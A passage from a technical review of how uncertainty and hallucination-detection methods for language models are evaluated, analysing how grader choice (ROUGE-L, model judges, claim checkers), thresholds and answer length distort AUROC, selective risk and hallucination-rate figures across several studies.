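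The thresholds also vary. Santilli and colleagues list four papers that used a ROUGE-L F1 threshold of 0.5 and two that tried values from 0.1 to 1.0. With a two-word reference, a threshold of 0.1 passes a correct answer of up to 38 words, while a threshold of 1.0 passes only those two words. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which retested several hallucination detectors, used a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3, citing the 2024 paper by Farquhar and colleagues. However, the survey by Santilli and colleagues lists 0.3 as the Farquhar paper's threshold for token F1.

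The grade can also depend on how the software implements a metric. ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of consecutive words, and BLEU counts matching runs of up to four. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that widely used implementations return zero when the answer or the reference is shorter than the required run. Every answer therefore fails under ROUGE-2 if the reference has one word, and under BLEU if it has fewer than four. Most references in their test sets had one or two words.

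### Length as a confidence score

Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty methods under seven graders. They had four models of about seven billion parameters (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral) answer questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. They told the models to answer in "a single brief but complete sentence", so most answers were longer than the reference answers.

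One of the methods is the product of token probabilities from the start of the report, called sequence probability. Perplexity uses the same probabilities p₁, …, p_L but averages over the L tokens of the answer:

perplexity = exp[−(1/L) · Σ log pᵢ]

If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.73 and a twenty-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.12. The longer answer therefore looks much less certain, although both answers have a perplexity of 1.11.

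Another method, semantic entropy, samples several answers to the same question and uses an entailment model to group those that mean the same thing. If group c has probability P(c), the uncertainty is

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) · log P(c)

This score is zero if every sample has the same meaning and 0.69 if the probability is split evenly between two meanings. The standard version adds up sequence probabilities to get each group's probability, so length can affect this score too.

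The researchers also trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. They trained one probe on labels from a model judge and another on labels from ROUGE-L recall.

Changing the grader changed the ranking of these methods, and sequence probability, perplexity and the probes moved the most. The researchers also tested a baseline that uses only answer length, in tokens or characters, and treats long answers as uncertain. This baseline was competitive when graders compared words or embeddings, but came last under AlignScore and the prompted judge.

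Length does so well under word overlap because extra words lower the F1 of a correct answer. Suppose every answer in a test set contained its two-word reference. With a threshold of 0.5, the grader would pass every answer of up to six words and fail every longer one. Length would have an AUROC of 1, even though all the answers were correct. Real test sets contain wrong answers too, which reduces the effect, but any confidence score that falls with length still benefits from it.

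### Comparing the graders with people

To find out which graders to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people label each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, 150 each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. The prompted judge and AlignScore agreed best with the human labels, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1. The ranking of the uncertainty methods was also more stable across these three graders than across the others.

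The annotators judged only whether an answer meant the same as the reference. They had instructions not to use their own knowledge and to accept extra details unless these introduced a contradiction, so an answer with the right name and an invented birthplace could pass. These labels support using a judge to recognise equivalent answers, but they provide little evidence about whether it can check added claims, which was harder in the previous section's experiments.

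How well ROUGE-L F1 and SentenceBERT agreed with the human labels depended heavily on the threshold. At some thresholds, these graders gave nearly every answer the same label and agreed with people no more than expected by chance. The best threshold also changed with the dataset and with how wordy the answers were. For BERTScore, the researchers used the threshold that agreed best with their annotators, which they could not have chosen without human labels.

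Scores that compare meanings are not necessarily better than scores that compare words, such as ROUGE. *The Illusion of Progress* tested how well five continuous scores predicted a model judge's labels. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers to prompts without examples, ROUGE had an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.769 for BERTScore and 0.830 for UniEval, a trained evaluation model. ROUGE also did best on Mistral-7B's answers. Much of the trouble with ROUGE therefore comes from turning its score into a yes-or-no grade with a threshold that suits only short answers.

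The evidence on AlignScore conflicts. In experiments by Ielanskyi and colleagues, it ranked uncertainty methods differently from all the other graders. They used its default settings and the smaller "base" model, and suggest that adjusting it might bring it closer to the others.

### Perplexity on Mistral's answers

*The Illusion of Progress* gives the clearest numbers. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each answered about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. The researchers graded every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L F1 at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The table gives the AUROC under ROUGE-L, then under the judge, for prompts without examples.

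| Confidence score | Mistral on NQ-Open | Llama on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 → 0.634 | 0.760 → 0.691 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 → 0.669 | 0.752 → 0.734 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 → 0.584 | 0.733 → 0.789 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 → 0.729 | 0.769 → 0.832 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 → 0.645 | 0.563 → 0.636 |

(Eigenscore measures how widely the model's internal representations of several sampled answers are spread. Length-normalised entropy averages token-level uncertainty over several samples.)

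On Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, length ranks first of the five methods under ROUGE-L and fourth under the judge, while semantic entropy goes from fourth to first. A researcher who used only ROUGE-L could reasonably conclude that word count was the best of the five.

The paper reports the fall in perplexity's AUROC from 0.852 to 0.584 as 45.9%, which is the difference divided by the lower value. The usual method, dividing by the starting value, gives 31%. The paper uses the usual method elsewhere, so the same change in one of its other scores is a 20.2% drop in one table and a 16.7% drop in another. Neither percentage is ideal, because guessing already scores 0.5. Perplexity's advantage over guessing fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

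On Mistral, AUROCs were mostly higher under ROUGE-L than under the judge, which suggests that ROUGE-L and the confidence scores share a bias. If ROUGE-L only made more random errors than the judge, its AUROCs should have been closer to 0.5.

Llama's results on TriviaQA look more like ordinary noise, because perplexity and both kinds of entropy did better under the judge. All three also rose on average across the three test sets, so the paper's conclusion that performance drops steeply across all methods is too strong. Mistral may have written longer answers, although both models were prompted to be as brief as possible. The judge passed similar shares of their answers to NQ-Open (39.0% for Mistral and 43.2% for Llama), but ROUGE-L passed only 7.8% of Mistral's and 24.2% of Llama's.

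The paper reports a correlation of −0.42 between perplexity and length for Mistral, so the model's longer answers tend to have lower perplexity and look more certain. ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers wrong, which should push the AUROC for perplexity below 0.5, but the paper reports 0.852. Every AUROC in its tables is at least 0.5, so the researchers may have reversed any score whose AUROC fell below that, although the paper does not mention doing this. If they did, the 0.852 comes from treating the answers with the highest perplexity as the most certain. Semantic entropy does not have this problem, because it rises with length on both models.

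### Does length really predict errors?

Length came last under model judges in the study by Santilli and colleagues, but it did better in the other two studies. In *The Illusion of Progress*, it had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.69 under the judge when the prompt contained no examples. With five examples, the average length of several sampled answers reached a mean of 0.713 on Mistral, compared with 0.694 for Eigenscore and 0.732 for semantic entropy. The paper suggests that a model that starts with an error tends to elaborate on it, so wrong answers really are longer.

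That may be true, but there are at least two other explanations. Refusals count as hallucinations in the judge's labels, and they are longer than short answers such as "Paris". With examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions. The judge may also be biased by length, as the judges in the previous section were. Santilli and colleagues asked for one complete sentence, so the answers vary less in length and a confidence score can benefit less from tracking it.

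### The 200 answers that people checked

*The Illusion of Progress* checked both graders against human labels for 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. Three people labelled each answer, with a kappa of 0.799 between them. The paper reports only precision, recall and agreement for each grader, but the following counts fit all of these figures.

| Grader | Correct answers rejected (of 130) | Hallucinated answers accepted (of 70) | Kappa with people |
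|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.3 | 100 | 3 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24 | 3 | 0.72 |

ROUGE-L's problem here is that it rejects correct answers. One passage in the paper says instead that ROUGE misses many hallucinations, but this contradicts the abstract and the reported recall of 0.957.

The researchers deliberately included cases where the two graders disagreed, so these error rates do not describe Mistral's answers in general. They describe the selection as balanced in the main text, but an appendix says they chose cases of disagreement. The graders cannot have disagreed on all 200 answers, because then exactly one of them would have caught each hallucination, and each caught 67 of the 70. The counts imply that the graders disagreed on between 76 and 130 answers. Estimating either grader's error rate on all the answers would require weighting the agreements and disagreements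 by how often each occurs in the full set.

The judge rejected 18% of the correct answers in this sample. If it rejected a similar share on the full set, the AUROCs based on its grades in the earlier comparisons are imperfect too, and the gap between ROUGE-L and the judge reflects errors by both.

### Examples in the prompt, and repeated sentences

If answer length causes much of the disagreement between graders, shorter answers should reduce it. *The Illusion of Progress* tested this with a prompt that included five sample questions with very short answers, such as "Paris" and "Seven". The new prompt changes the model's answers, but each set of answers still has grades from two graders.

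On Llama's answers, the graders then gave almost the same average AUROC for perplexity (0.783 and 0.784). On Mistral's, their averages for answer length moved closer together, from 0.908 and 0.644 to 0.865 and 0.693, but the gap for length-normalised entropy roughly doubled.

The examples also raised Mistral's accuracy on NQ-Open from 7.8% to 20.9% according to ROUGE-L, but lowered it from 39.0% to 35.8% according to the judge. As with InstructGPT in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, most of the apparent gain came from the format of the answers.

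A second test lengthened the answers by repeating their sentences, without adding any information. The AUROC under ROUGE-L rose anyway:

| Test set | Original | Repeated once | Repeated twice | Repeated four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

The F1 formula suggests why. Repeating an answer adds words but no new matches. With a two-word reference and a threshold of 0.3, an answer can have at most 11 words, so an answer repeated once passes only if the original had five words or fewer, and one repeated four times passes only if it had two. The grader therefore separates the very shortest answers from the rest, which a length-related score can do easily.

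The paper does not name the confidence score in this test. The starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match those for perplexity, but the value for SQuAD does not. The experiment shows that repetition can raise a measured AUROC, but the sizes of the increases are hard to interpret without knowing which score was used.

### Choosing a favourable grader

When the ranking of confidence scores depends on the grader, researchers proposing a new score can pick the grader that ranks it highest. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much this could help. They compared 14 methods on question-answering test sets and counted how often each finished in the top three, first with results averaged over several model judges and then with whichever grader gave that method its best result.

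| Method | Top three, average of judges | Top three, most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Probability of the model's single best answer (G-NLL) | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56.2% | 66.7% |
| TokenSAR, which weights tokens by importance | 6.2% | 6.2% |

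Perplexity went from rarely making the top three to making it almost half the time, with the same answers and scores. Only TokenSAR gained nothing. The right-hand column shows each method's result under its most favorable grader, so its rows do not rank the methods under any single grader. Most of the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests about 16 experiments. If so, a change in one experiment would move a percentage by about six points. The averaged judges are also only a proxy for correctness, since people did not label these answers.

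A researcher who tries a few thresholds and reports the one with the clearest results may favour the new method without intending to. Fixing the grader and threshold before looking at the results would prevent this, but the chosen grader could still be inaccurate.

The same study compared different graders' full rankings of methods. On SQuAD and on CoQA, a test set of conversational questions, the rankings differed mainly between model judges and word-overlap graders. The judges' rankings were closer to those of ROUGE-2 and BLEU than to those of the other ROUGE versions, even though the software fault makes ROUGE-2 and BLEU automatically mark many short answers wrong. Two graders can therefore rank methods similarly even when one grades badly.

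### Averaging over judges

Ielanskyi and colleagues' remedy is the average of AUROCs over several judges and prompts mentioned earlier, which they call SP-MoJI, for "selective prediction using mixture of judges and instructions":

SP-MoJI = (1/K) · Σ AUROCₖ, for k from 1 to K

where AUROCₖ comes from the k-th combination of judge, prompt and sampling run. They used two prompts with judges from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek families. All the grading for their experiments cost about $40, because each judge had to write only a word or two per answer.

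With one judge, the standard deviation of the measured AUROC reached 0.04. An AUROC of 0.75 might then have a 95% interval of about 0.67 to 0.83, which is wide enough to hide most differences between methods. Using four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

The halving follows from how the researchers calculated it. They drew random samples with replacement from the AUROCs of 14 judge runs and measured how much the sample averages varied. The standard deviation of an average of K independent draws falls as 1/√K, so using four draws always halves it. The useful finding is the 0.04, which measures how much the result depends on the choice of judge.

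This calculation can't detect an error that all the judges share. Write the result from judge k as

AUROCₖ = true AUROC + b + eₖ

where b is the error common to every judge and eₖ is the part specific to judge k. Averaging over many judges makes the eₖ terms cancel, but leaves b unchanged. If every judge fails long correct answers, the average will still favour a confidence score that distrusts long answers, and the small spread will make the result look more reliable than it is.

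Part of b is the shrinkage towards 0.5 that even random grading errors cause. In the earlier example, where half the answers were correct and the grader flipped 10% of its labels, a true AUROC of 0.80 became 0.74. Averaging the AUROCs from three such judges would still give 0.74, even if they made their mistakes independently. Taking a majority vote on each answer before calculating the AUROC would reduce the error rate to 2.8% and give 0.78. But that improvement depends on the judges making different mistakes, and the strong judges discussed in the previous section often disagreed with the human labels on the same answers.

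Ielanskyi and colleagues found an example of a shared error on COLLIE, a test in which a model writes text to satisfy stated constraints and a program checks whether it does. Judges that compared the text with a reference did not reproduce the program's ranking of uncertainty methods, because a text can meet every constraint and have nothing in common with the reference. Only the largest judges came close, and only when the prompt presented the reference as an example. Adding more judges with the original prompt would have made the ranking steadier but still wrong. The researchers recommend exact grading instead of judges for tasks such as COLLIE and programming, where unit tests can check the answer.

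### When the judge and the confidence score share a model

Santilli and colleagues expect that when a judge and a confidence score come from the same model, the errors they share will have a limited effect, because judges make relatively few mistakes.

This problem is most obvious for P(True), a method that asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of "True" as the confidence score. The method is effectively a model judge without a reference answer. Suppose the same model also grades the answers, and 10 of its 200 most confident answers are wrong. If it marks eight of those 10 correct because of the same errors that gave them high confidence scores, the measured selective risk is 1% when the true risk is 5%.

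Seeing the reference answer should prevent many of these mistakes, but none of the three studies measured how many remain. Some of the studies are more exposed to them than others. *The Illusion of Progress* used GPT-4o-mini to grade answers from Llama and Mistral models, which are unrelated to it. Santilli and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to grade answers from several models, including the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Ielanskyi and colleagues used Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models both to answer questions and to grade the answers, and 11 of their 16 judge configurations used Llama 3 models.

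A probe can share a judge's errors even when the models are unrelated, because it learns from the judge's labels. If the judge tends to reject correct answers to a certain type of question, the probe will learn to predict "incorrect" for that type, and the same judge's grades will match that prediction at test time. Testing the probe on human labels, or at least on those of an unrelated judge, would show whether it had learned to predict correctness or the judge's grading tendencies.

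### What happens to the risk–coverage curve

All three studies report AUROCs, and none redraws a risk–coverage curve under a second grader. The published numbers allow a rough estimate. For Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, the share of answers marked wrong gives the risk at full coverage. For lower coverage, assume that the confidence scores of the answers marked correct and those marked wrong follow two bell curves of equal width. The AUROC then determines the distance between the curves, in standard deviations:

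d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Using semantic entropy, with its AUROC of 0.836 under ROUGE-L and 0.729 under the judge, gives:

| Coverage | Selective risk, ROUGE-L | Selective risk, judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 92% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 25% |

Only the first row comes directly from the paper, and real scores do not follow neat bell curves, but the direction is clear. ROUGE-L makes semantic entropy look better at ranking answers and the system look much less safe to use. It marks only 7.8% of the answers correct, so even a perfect ranking would have a measured risk of 22% at a coverage of 0.1. A paper that reported only the AUROC would not show this higher risk.

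Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, draw risk–coverage curves, but with only one model judge. They tested four models of three to eight billion parameters on general and medical questions. On biomedical questions, the risk for Ministral 8B's entropy-based scores stayed at or above 15% at every useful coverage. The researchers attribute this to "confidently wrong" answers, which the model repeats when sampled several times. Combining the scores with a probe trained on the judge's labels lowered the minimum risk.

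Their explanation is plausible, and they show that many of a Qwen model's wrong answers on TriviaQA have a semantic entropy of zero. But false rejections also create a floor, as derived earlier, and a probe could lower it by learning which questions the judge tends to misgrade. The gain over semantic entropy was also small: excess AURC, the area above that of a perfect ranking, fell from 0.132 to 0.114, a drop smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so a coverage of 0.1 corresponds to about 15 answers. A person could recheck the few that the judge marked wrong in an afternoon and find out how much of the floor comes from the model and how much from the judge.

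## Partly correct answers, refusals and the hallucination rate

Many replies can't be graded simply as right or wrong. A model may give half of the answer, offer two names when the question asks for one, or say that it doesn't know. Benchmarks count such replies differently, so two papers can report very different error rates for the same answers, even if their graders agree about what is wrong with each one.

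Suppose a model receives 100 questions. It answers 60 correctly, 10 partly correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines the other 10.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 20/100 | 20% |
| Wrong answers as a share of those answered | 20/90 | 22% |
| Wrong answers as a share of everything not correct | 20/40 | 50% |
| Wrong and partly correct answers as a share of those answered | 30/90 | 33% |
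| Wrong, partly correct and declined as a share of all questions | 40/100 | 40% |

The 22% and the 33% are both selective risks, and they differ only in whether a partly correct answer counts as an error. The 40% is the share of questions without a fully correct answer. The 50% is the hallucination rate as Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) define it in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis. A paper could call any of the five figures a hallucination rate, so readers need the formula to interpret the number.

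### What a risk of 5% means

A grader can mark a partly correct answer as simply correct or incorrect, give it a loss between 0 and 1, or split it into claims and grade each one. The table shows what a 5% risk could mean for 1,000 answers. The last row assumes 20 claims per answer.

| Treatment | One way to reach 5% | Another way to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no label | 50 answers are wrong | none |
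| Graded loss | 50 answers are worthless | every answer loses 5% |
| Separate claims | 50 answers contain only false claims | every answer contains one false claim |

When each answer is graded as right or wrong, a selective risk of 5% means that one in twenty of the answers given is wrong. With a graded loss or claim-by-claim grading, the same 5% could come from a system that is usually right but occasionally gives a useless answer, or from one that makes a small error in every answer. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, an answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95²⁰).

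The loss 1 − F1 suits answers made of separate items, such as a list of names extracted from a document. It suits sentences much less well. A model that always gave a correct two-word answer plus one harmless extra word would have a token F1 of 0.8, and so a measured risk of 20%, even though its answers were never wrong.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) applies the same risk limits to both kinds of loss. For extracting named entities and filling in the fields of a JSON record (a structured data format), the loss is 1 − F1 over the entities or fields. For question answering, it is 0 or 1 by exact match. On the JSON task, the mean loss was 3.3% and no single loss exceeded 0.33. At least about one record in ten must have contained an error, because fewer faulty records could not produce that mean. Someone who needs the whole record to be right therefore faces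 a risk of about 10% or more, at least three times the reported figure.

The variance of the loss can show which kind of 5% a paper is reporting. A yes-or-no loss with mean μ has variance μ(1 − μ), which would be 0.032 for the JSON task. Kotte reports 0.007, so the errors there are small and spread over many records. On NQ-Open the formula gives 0.158 and the reported variance is 0.156, as expected for exact match. (The mean loss on NQ-Open was 80%, and earlier human regrading suggests that many of those "errors" were correct answers.)

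### Eight classes of answer

A more detailed scheme can record what kind of fault an answer has. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers into eight classes, from best to worst. Two people used the classes to label the answers that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-8B gave to 1,000 questions. The table gives invented example answers to the request "Name three cities in Europe", with "Paris, Rome and Madrid" as the reference answer.

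| Class | Example | GPT-4o | Gemini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "Paris, Rome and Madrid" | 111 | 84 | 48 |
| Equivalent | "The capitals of France, Italy and Spain" | 268 | 232 | 296 |
| Alternative-correct | "Vienna, Oslo and Prague" | 235 | 102 | 242 |
| Overinclusive-valid | "Paris, Rome and Madrid, all of them capitals" | 213 | 114 | 225 |
| Partial | "Paris and Rome" | 37 | 251 | 73 |
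| Overinclusive-invalid | "Paris, Rome, Madrid and Cairo" | 6 | 7 | 16 |
| Invalid | "Cairo, Lima and Tokyo" | 123 | 206 | 91 |
| Contradictory | "Europe has no cities" | 6 | 3 | 8 |

The top three classes count as equally good. Each column adds up to 999, so one answer per model seems to be missing. No class covers declined answers.

These counts make it possible to calculate each model's error rate under several rules.

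| Rule | GPT-4o | Gemini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial answers count as correct | 13.5% | 21.6% | 11.5% |
| Partial answers count as half an error | 15.4% | 34.2% | 15.2% |
| Partial answers count as wrong | 17.2% | 46.7% | 18.8% |
| Only exact and equivalent answers count as correct | 62.1% | 68.4% | 65.6% |

Gemini's error rate more than doubles when partial answers count as errors. GPT-4o and Qwen swap places, but the margins are small enough to be chance. The grading rule in the last row is close to reference faithfulness, and under it all three models appear to fail most of the time. Alternative-correct answers are common here, probably because the questions come from multiple-choice tests, and a question with one right option can have several right answers when the options are removed.

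Yotkova and colleagues also built a dataset of 8,827 answers, mostly to test whether automatic scores follow the order of the classes. A language model helped to write and label the answers, and people relabelled 1,638 of them. Cohen's kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.779. It rose to 0.879 when disagreements were weighted by the squared distance between the two classes, so most disagreements were between neighbouring classes. Only one person relabelled each of these answers, so we don't know how often two people would agree.

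Their own score, CAP, turns the question and each answer into a statement and runs an entailment model in both directions, giving 85% of the weight to the direction from reference to answer. CAP correctly ordered two answers from different classes 77.7% of the time, compared with 61.1% for COMET, the best of the older scores they tested, and 55.4% for ROUGE-L.

CAP did very badly on one comparison. The scheme ranks a correct answer with a true addition above a partial answer, but CAP did so in only 16% of pairs, where guessing would get half right. If the reference is "Paris, Rome and Madrid", it entails the partial answer "Paris and Rome", which therefore scores well. An answer that names all three cities and adds that they are capitals scores badly because the reference doesn't mention capitals. CAP also gave GPT-4o's alternative-correct answers an average of 0.32 and its partial answers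 0.36. With 1 − CAP as a graded loss, these fully correct answers would have an average loss of 0.68, slightly more than the partial ones.

Yotkova and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the classes is a choice. Someone who wants brevity might prefer the partial answer to the one with additions.

### Risk claim by claim

A biography of several paragraphs will almost always contain a mistake, so a single yes-or-no label for the whole text gives little information. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) grade claims separately to draw risk–coverage curves for long answers. Their method, selective abstraction, makes doubtful claims vaguer instead of deleting them.

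The model writes a response and splits it into short claims, then states its confidence in each one. For every claim below a confidence threshold, it writes vaguer versions and rates those too. The method keeps the most specific version that meets the threshold, or drops the claim if none does. The model then joins the remaining claims into a new text.

For a text with claims a₁, …, aₙ,

risk = 1 − (1/n) · Σ correct(aᵢ)

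where correct(aᵢ) is 1 if a checker finds evidence for the claim and 0 otherwise. Coverage can no longer be the share of questions answered, because the system always answers. It is the information in the new text divided by the information in the original. The information in a claim c depends on how many things it could describe:

I(c) = 1 − log(number of entities that fit c) / log(number of entities of that type)

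The knowledge base Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore carries 0.39 units of information, "born in England" carries 0.28, and "is a person", which is true of everyone listed, carries none.

Goren and colleagues tested five models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions on other subjects. Making claims vaguer gave a lower AURC than deleting them for every model on both sets. Averaged over the models and multiplied by 100, AURC was 38.5 against 47.2 on the biographies and 22.1 against 25.8 on the other questions. A simpler method, in which the model rewrites each doubtful claim once, came much closer: 15.4 against 16.7 on the biographies. (Each comparison covers only the range of coverage that both methods reached, so the 15.4 and the 38.5 are not comparable, and neither is comparable with an AURC for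 whole answers.)

The result also depends on how finely the text is divided into claims. "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897" contains three claims if the date is one claim and five if the day, month and year count separately. If only the day were wrong, the risk would be 33% with three claims and 20% with five.

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) argue in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* that splitting answers into claims and checking them adds enough label noise to severely skew comparisons of confidence scores. They avoid both steps by using tasks with one correct output, such as matrix multiplication, so that a program can check every unit of an answer exactly. Across more than 50 models, confidence scores often failed to distinguish correct entries from incorrect ones, even where they worked for whole lines.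 A score's usefulness may therefore depend on the size of the unit being graded.

They also distinguish two ways of calculating AUROC over units. When units from all answers are pooled, a score can do well by separating easy questions from hard ones. Comparing units only within the same answer tests how well the score separates faulty parts from correct ones, and a reader of a long answer needs to know which parts are faulty. Their tasks have exact solutions, though, and a model's confidence in a matrix entry may behave differently from its confidence in a date of birth.

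### What the claim checker adds

Goren and colleagues check claims with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that searches Wikipedia. It marks a claim unsupported if it finds evidence against the claim or no evidence at all. They compared its labels with human labels on 500 claims, of which 273 were correct, and report a precision of 0.922 and a recall of 0.905. Those figures imply the following counts.

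| Human label | Checker: supported | Checker: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (273) | 247 | 26 |
| Incorrect (227) | 21 | 206 |

The sensitivity q₁ is then 0.905 and the specificity q₀ is 0.907. If these rates are constant, the formula from the theory section gives

measured risk = 0.095 + 0.812 × true risk

The checker wrongly rejects 9.5% of true claims on average, so a text with no false claims would have a measured risk of 9.5%. In one of the paper's examples, an account of the 1967 Marburg virus outbreak, the strictest threshold reduced the measured risk from 25.9% to 5.6%. Since this is below the false rejection rate, the text may have no errors left, but it could still have one or two.

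The checker's error rates may depend on how specific a claim is. The 500 claims included vague and specific ones, but the paper reports only the overall rates. It might be easier to confirm from Wikipedia that somebody was born in the 1890s than to confirm an exact date. Or a vague remark, such as that a campaign "relied on sharing", might be true without appearing on any page. Raising the confidence threshold makes claims vaguer, so either pattern would make the error rates vary with the threshold and change the shape of the curve. It would also bias the comparison with deletion, which leaves the surviving claims as specific as before.

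gpt-oss-120b was also one of the five models tested. Searching Wikipedia should prevent most of the errors that a model shares with itself, but the paper's pooled validation can't confirm this.

Coverage has measurement error too. One person used web research to estimate the information kept in 100 of the claims, and the Wikidata figure was within 0.05 of that estimate for only half of them. The correlation was 0.80, so Wikidata counts rank claims by specificity roughly correctly but are often far off for a single claim.

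### How vagueness lowers the measured risk

gpt-oss-20b wrote a biography of the film director George Cukor, who was born on July 7, 1899 and died on January 24, 1983. The table shows how it changed as the confidence threshold rose.

| Threshold | Measured risk | Information kept | Birth | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.8% | 100% | August 4, 1899 | August 11, 1993, aged 94 |
| 75 | 38.2% | 68.2% | the 1890s | August 11, 1993, aged 94 |
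| 98 | 16.7% | 17.9% | the 1890s | was "an older adult" |

The false birthday became true once it was reduced to a decade. The false date of death remained at the middle threshold because the model was confident in it. At the highest threshold, the text is mostly true but tells the reader almost nothing. Reporting only the fall in risk from 70% to 17% would make this look like a great improvement, so readers also need to know that coverage is 18%.

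A system can still lower its measured risk by padding its text, because the risk formula gives each claim the same weight while coverage weights claims by information. If two of a text's ten claims are false, its risk is 20%. Adding ten true but empty claims would halve the risk and leave coverage nearly unchanged. False claims also count towards coverage, so deleting an invented date lowers it. Weighting risk by information as well would fix the padding problem, but the information estimates would then affect both risk and coverage.

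Some vague answers are useful. A doctor who is unsure of the exact date of an operation does better to give the year than to guess the day or say nothing. Goren and colleagues report that people and model judges generally preferred the abstracted texts to the originals, though the margins varied between models.

### SimpleQA's three grades

Short factual questions leave less room for vagueness, but graders still have to decide how to treat incomplete answers. SimpleQA grades an answer as correct if it fully contains the reference answer and contradicts nothing in it. An answer that contradicts the reference in any way, even with hedging, is incorrect. An answer that neither fully contains the reference nor contradicts it is graded as not attempted.

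Wei and colleagues read 100 answers from each of the three grades and disagreed with the model judge on two of the 300. They note that this was not a formal study. The answers also came from models that were often wrong, so most of the answers marked incorrect were incorrect. When the same kind of judge graded the careful human described earlier, who was rarely wrong, over a quarter of the answers it marked incorrect were correct.

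The paper reports the share of each grade for eight models, so all three rates can be calculated. The models are old, but their results show how much the rates depend on the denominator.

| Model | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those answered | Wrong, of everything not correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20% | 79% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 56% | 51% |
| o1-preview | 48% | 53% | 84% |
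| GPT-4o | 61% | 61% | 98% |

Claude 3 Haiku looks the safest of the four models by two of these measures and by far the worst by the other. It declined three quarters of the questions, so it made few errors in total, but four out of five answers it gave were wrong. GPT-4o declined only 1% of the questions, so nearly all its failures were errors rather than refusals.

SimpleQA's headline figure is an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With c correct, i incorrect and n not attempted,

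F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

An extra guess raises the F-score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score, so a model with an F-score of 40% gains from any guess that is more than 20% likely to be right. This threshold is lower than the one given by Wei and colleagues, who warn that the F-score rewards a model for guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure.

One proposed alternative gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a declined question and −p for a wrong answer. A guess then raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above p/(1 + p), which is 90% when p is 9.

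### AA-Omniscience's four grades

AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Its instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash then grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini because it agreed with human grading more closely than three other models did, but they don't report the level of agreement.

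With c correct, p partly correct, i incorrect and a declined answers,

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

In the 100-question example, the hallucination rate is 50% and the index is 40. The index applies a penalty of 1 to each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score when the model is more than 50% sure. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth among the 36 models at launch.

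The hallucination rate estimates how often a model gives a false answer when it can't give the right one, not what share of its answers are wrong. The last column below, calculated from the figures published in November 2025, leaves out partly correct answers because the paper doesn't report how many there were.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of those graded correct or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
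| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% (from its index) | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate is less than a third of GPT-5's, but the two models are wrong on about the same share of the questions they answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku declines many more questions and answers far fewer correctly.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model answers more questions correctly. Suppose a model gets 80 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10, for a hallucination rate of 50%. If a newer version correctly answers nine of the declined questions and its other responses stay the same, its hallucination rate rises to 10/11, or 91%, although its selective risk falls from 11% to 10%.

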